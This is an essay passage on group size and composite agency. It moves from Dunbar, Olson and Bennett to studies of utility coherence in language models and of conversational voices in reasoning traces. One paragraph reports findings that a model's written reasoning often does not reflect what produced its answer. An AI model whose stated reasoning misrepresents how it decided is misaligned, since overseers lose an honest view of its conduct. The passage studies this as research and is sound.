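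The exact threshold is doubtful. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation from primate brains in 2021, one of their methods gave a range from 4 to 520. In *A Promise Theory Perspective on The Role of Intent in Group Dynamics*, Burgess and Dunbar (2024) instead propose that people gather around a common priority until the effort of attending to the group outweighs the benefit. They support this with data on groups of Wikipedia editors. Dunbar's typical group sizes are roughly 5, 15, 50 and 150, each about three times the last, even though life in a group of 5 is very different from life in a group of 150.

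The economist Mancur Olson found another effect of size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The larger a group is, the further it tends to fall short of providing what would benefit all its members. Suppose the $n$ breweries in a town can pay for a beer festival. If they spend $q$ thousand dollars altogether, they gain $20\sqrt{q}$ thousand in extra sales, which they share equally. They would do best together by spending \$100,000. But each brewery pays the full cost of any dollar it adds and gets only $1/n$ of the gain, so it stops when

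$$\frac{10}{n\sqrt{q}} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{100}{n^2}$$

Two breweries will spend \$25,000 in total, and ten will spend only \$1,000 in total. If each brewery instead gained the same from the festival however many there were, total spending wouldn't fall as the group grew, but it would be further and further below the best amount.

Olson also wrote that a large group can overcome this problem by rewarding members who contribute, forcing everyone to contribute, or dividing into small groups that join in a federation. Such a federation looks a lot like Ngo's coalitions of coalitions, but it means that a large group needs an internal structure that a group of three doesn't.

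### Scale as a parameter

A scale-free theory can account for much of this by treating scale as a parameter, much as physics covers both bacteria and whales with one theory. Olson's $n$ and Hamilton's $r$ work this way, since each belongs to a formula that holds at every level and predicts different behaviour for different values. Other parameters could describe how easily members can leave, how well they can check one another's claims and how quickly selection replaces them.

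Ngo also replies to the idea that individuals are special by arguing that anyone who theorises about individuals has already decided which clusters of parts count as individuals. That is true, but selection offers a reason to count some clusters and not others.

If we treat scale as a parameter, we can no longer apply a finding about parliaments to minds without first measuring the parameters of both. The theory would also explain nothing if it needed a new parameter for every level. But the approach does suggest something to observe, as the commenter asked. If five drives and five business partners are equally unable to leave, equally able to check one another and equally dependent on a common result, they should settle their disputes in similar ways. If they don't, something about the level itself matters. Nobody has run such a comparison, and measuring these things for drives would be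 very hard.

### How lower levels limit higher ones

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett proves a theorem that applies to any two neighbouring levels. He argues that living things learn with little data and energy because their cells and organs adapt along with the whole organism, whereas in most AI systems only the upper layers of software adapt.

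Bennett describes each layer by a finite *vocabulary* of conditions that can hold of it. A *policy* commits the layer to some of these conditions. The policy's *weakness* $W$ is the number of ways to complete it with further compatible commitments, including adding none. Each completion gives the next layer up one word of its own vocabulary, though two completions that hold in exactly the same states share a word. If $W_i$ is the weakness of the policy that layer $i$ follows, and $W_{i+1}$ is the greatest weakness of any correct policy at the next layer, then

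$$W_{i+1} \le 2^{W_i}$$

The proof is by counting. The next layer has at most $W_i$ words, which can form at most $2^{W_i}$ combinations, and every way of completing a policy is one of them. Bennett measures a layer's adaptability by $W_{i+1}$ minus the number of correct outputs, so the lower layer also limits adaptability.

Suppose the workers at the brewery can brew, deliver and serve, in any combination. If their policy commits them only to brewing, they can add delivering, serving, both or neither, so $W_i = 4$ and the ceiling for the layer above is 16. If it commits them to brewing and delivering, $W_i = 2$ and the ceiling is 4. If it commits them to all three, $W_i = 1$ and the ceiling is 2.

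Bennett concludes that a higher layer can become more adaptable only if the layer below becomes less constrained. That follows only when the higher layer has reached its ceiling, which is usually very high. With 20 completions below, the ceiling is over a million. A policy can also be weak without ever changing. A computer's processor, for example, leaves open an enormous number of programs but never adapts. The number of completions also depends on the vocabulary. If we add the word "brew-and-deliver" to the workers' vocabulary, the policy of brewing has 8 completions instead of 4, although the workers can't do anything new. Bennett wants the measure to depend on vocabulary because different bodies have different vocabularies, but here the body is the same.

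Bennett also describes how wholes break up. A collective can act as one only if some policy is acceptable to every part. Suppose Alice can work Monday to Wednesday, Bob Tuesday to Thursday, and Carol Wednesday to Friday. All three can meet only on Wednesday. If the landlord closes the building on Wednesdays, no day suits all three, but Alice and Bob can still meet on Tuesday without Carol. Bennett compares this kind of breakup to cancer, though only as an analogy, and recommends constraining parts as little as possible.

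That advice seems to fit the meeting better than it fits cancer. Cancer cells multiply partly because they have escaped the body's controls, and loosening those controls would help them. The model also leaves out bargaining, so Carol can't agree to come in on a Tuesday in exchange for something else. Bennett illustrates the theorem with armies, drone swarms and economies, but he describes these as thought experiments rather than empirical proof. He has shown that one inequality can link cells to organs and workers to managers, but it is unknown how often it limits any of them in practice.

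### Coherence in language models

In research on language models, "scale" usually means the size of a model rather than the level of an agent. Measurements of how models change with size are still relevant to composite agency, because they can show whether a system that nobody designed to maximise a single utility function comes to behave as if it were maximising one.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and made them say which they preferred. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Since answers can depend on which option comes first, the researchers asked in both orders and combined the results. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve instead of being a fixed number. If outcomes $a$ and $b$ have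 mean utilities $m_a$ and $m_b$ and variances $v_a$ and $v_b$, the language model picks $a$ with probability

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{v_a + v_b}}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. Their preferences were more decided, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The utilities they gave to gambles were also closer to the average utility of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

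The method can't show whether a model's preferences have gaps like those of a veto committee, because the model must answer "A" or "B" even if it can't rank the two. An even split of answers could reflect indifference, a gap, or a tendency to pick whichever option comes first, which produces a 50% split when each question is asked in both orders. Some of the increase in decisiveness might therefore come from larger models losing this tendency. The models tested are also old by now, with GPT-4o among the most capable.

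Later studies question whether these preferences motivate models in other settings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and offered to reward good work with outcomes the models had ranked highly. A blind panel of other models judged the quality. They conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere. But a model might also ignore a reward because it doubts it will receive it, so this is evidence against a simple reading of the preferences more than against their existence.

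According to the related work survey in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues found that the consistency of models' values depends strongly on how researchers ask about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

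Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' estimates of what a person wants are consistent. If a model says someone would pay \$30 for a kettle and \$20 for a lamp, it should also say that they would pay \$10 to swap the lamp for the kettle. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can have consistent preferences and still be bad at estimating someone else's.

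None of these results can show whether a model has subagents, because a coalition whose members have agreed to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities would pass every test of coherence, and a single agent that answers carelessly would fail. Growing coherence could mean that a model's subagents have reached better bargains, that it has fewer of them, or that it misreads fewer questions.

### Voices in a chain of reasoning

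A more direct approach is to look for the parts in what a model writes. *Reasoning models* write out a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected traces on 8,262 problems from two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary chat models. They used another language model to judge which traces read like a conversation. After they adjusted for length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective.

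The judge also divided each trace into voices and described their personalities. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who kept checking assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would also find several voices in one person who is thinking aloud and changes her mind.

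In the first of two experiments, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of R1 that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27% to 55%, while weakening the pattern lowered it to 24%. Strengthening the pattern made the traces more conversational, but the model also checked its results much more often. Surprise may therefore help simply by making a reasoner recheck its work, with no second party involved.

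In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on these puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Questions and conflicts between perspectives still became more common. Attempts to reconcile perspectives barely increased, which they take to mean that the approaches compete rather than combine. In a variant, they first trained some copies on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue group reached 38% accuracy and the monologue group 28%. This is good evidence that writing in dialogue helps small models learn simple puzzles. A copy without this initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue group, but by then it had also become more conversational.

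A written trace can also mislead us about how a model got its answer. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that the text often isn't what produced the answer, particularly when several copies of a model debate one another. In its experiments, debate tended to preserve accuracy but made the written reasoning a less faithful guide to the answer. These experiments didn't study a single model's trace, but they are a reason not to assume that a disagreement in the trace reflects one inside the network.

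Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the traces are a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. A voice would count as a subagent only if it had beliefs or goals of its own that help us predict what it does next. Training rewards or penalises the whole trace, much as selection acts on a whole organism, so there is little reason to expect voices with separate interests. A researcher could check by giving only the sceptic a preference for answers that use the number 25. If the sceptic then began to find fault with good solutions that left out 25, and the other voices learned to discount its objections, the voices would be behaving like members of a coalition.
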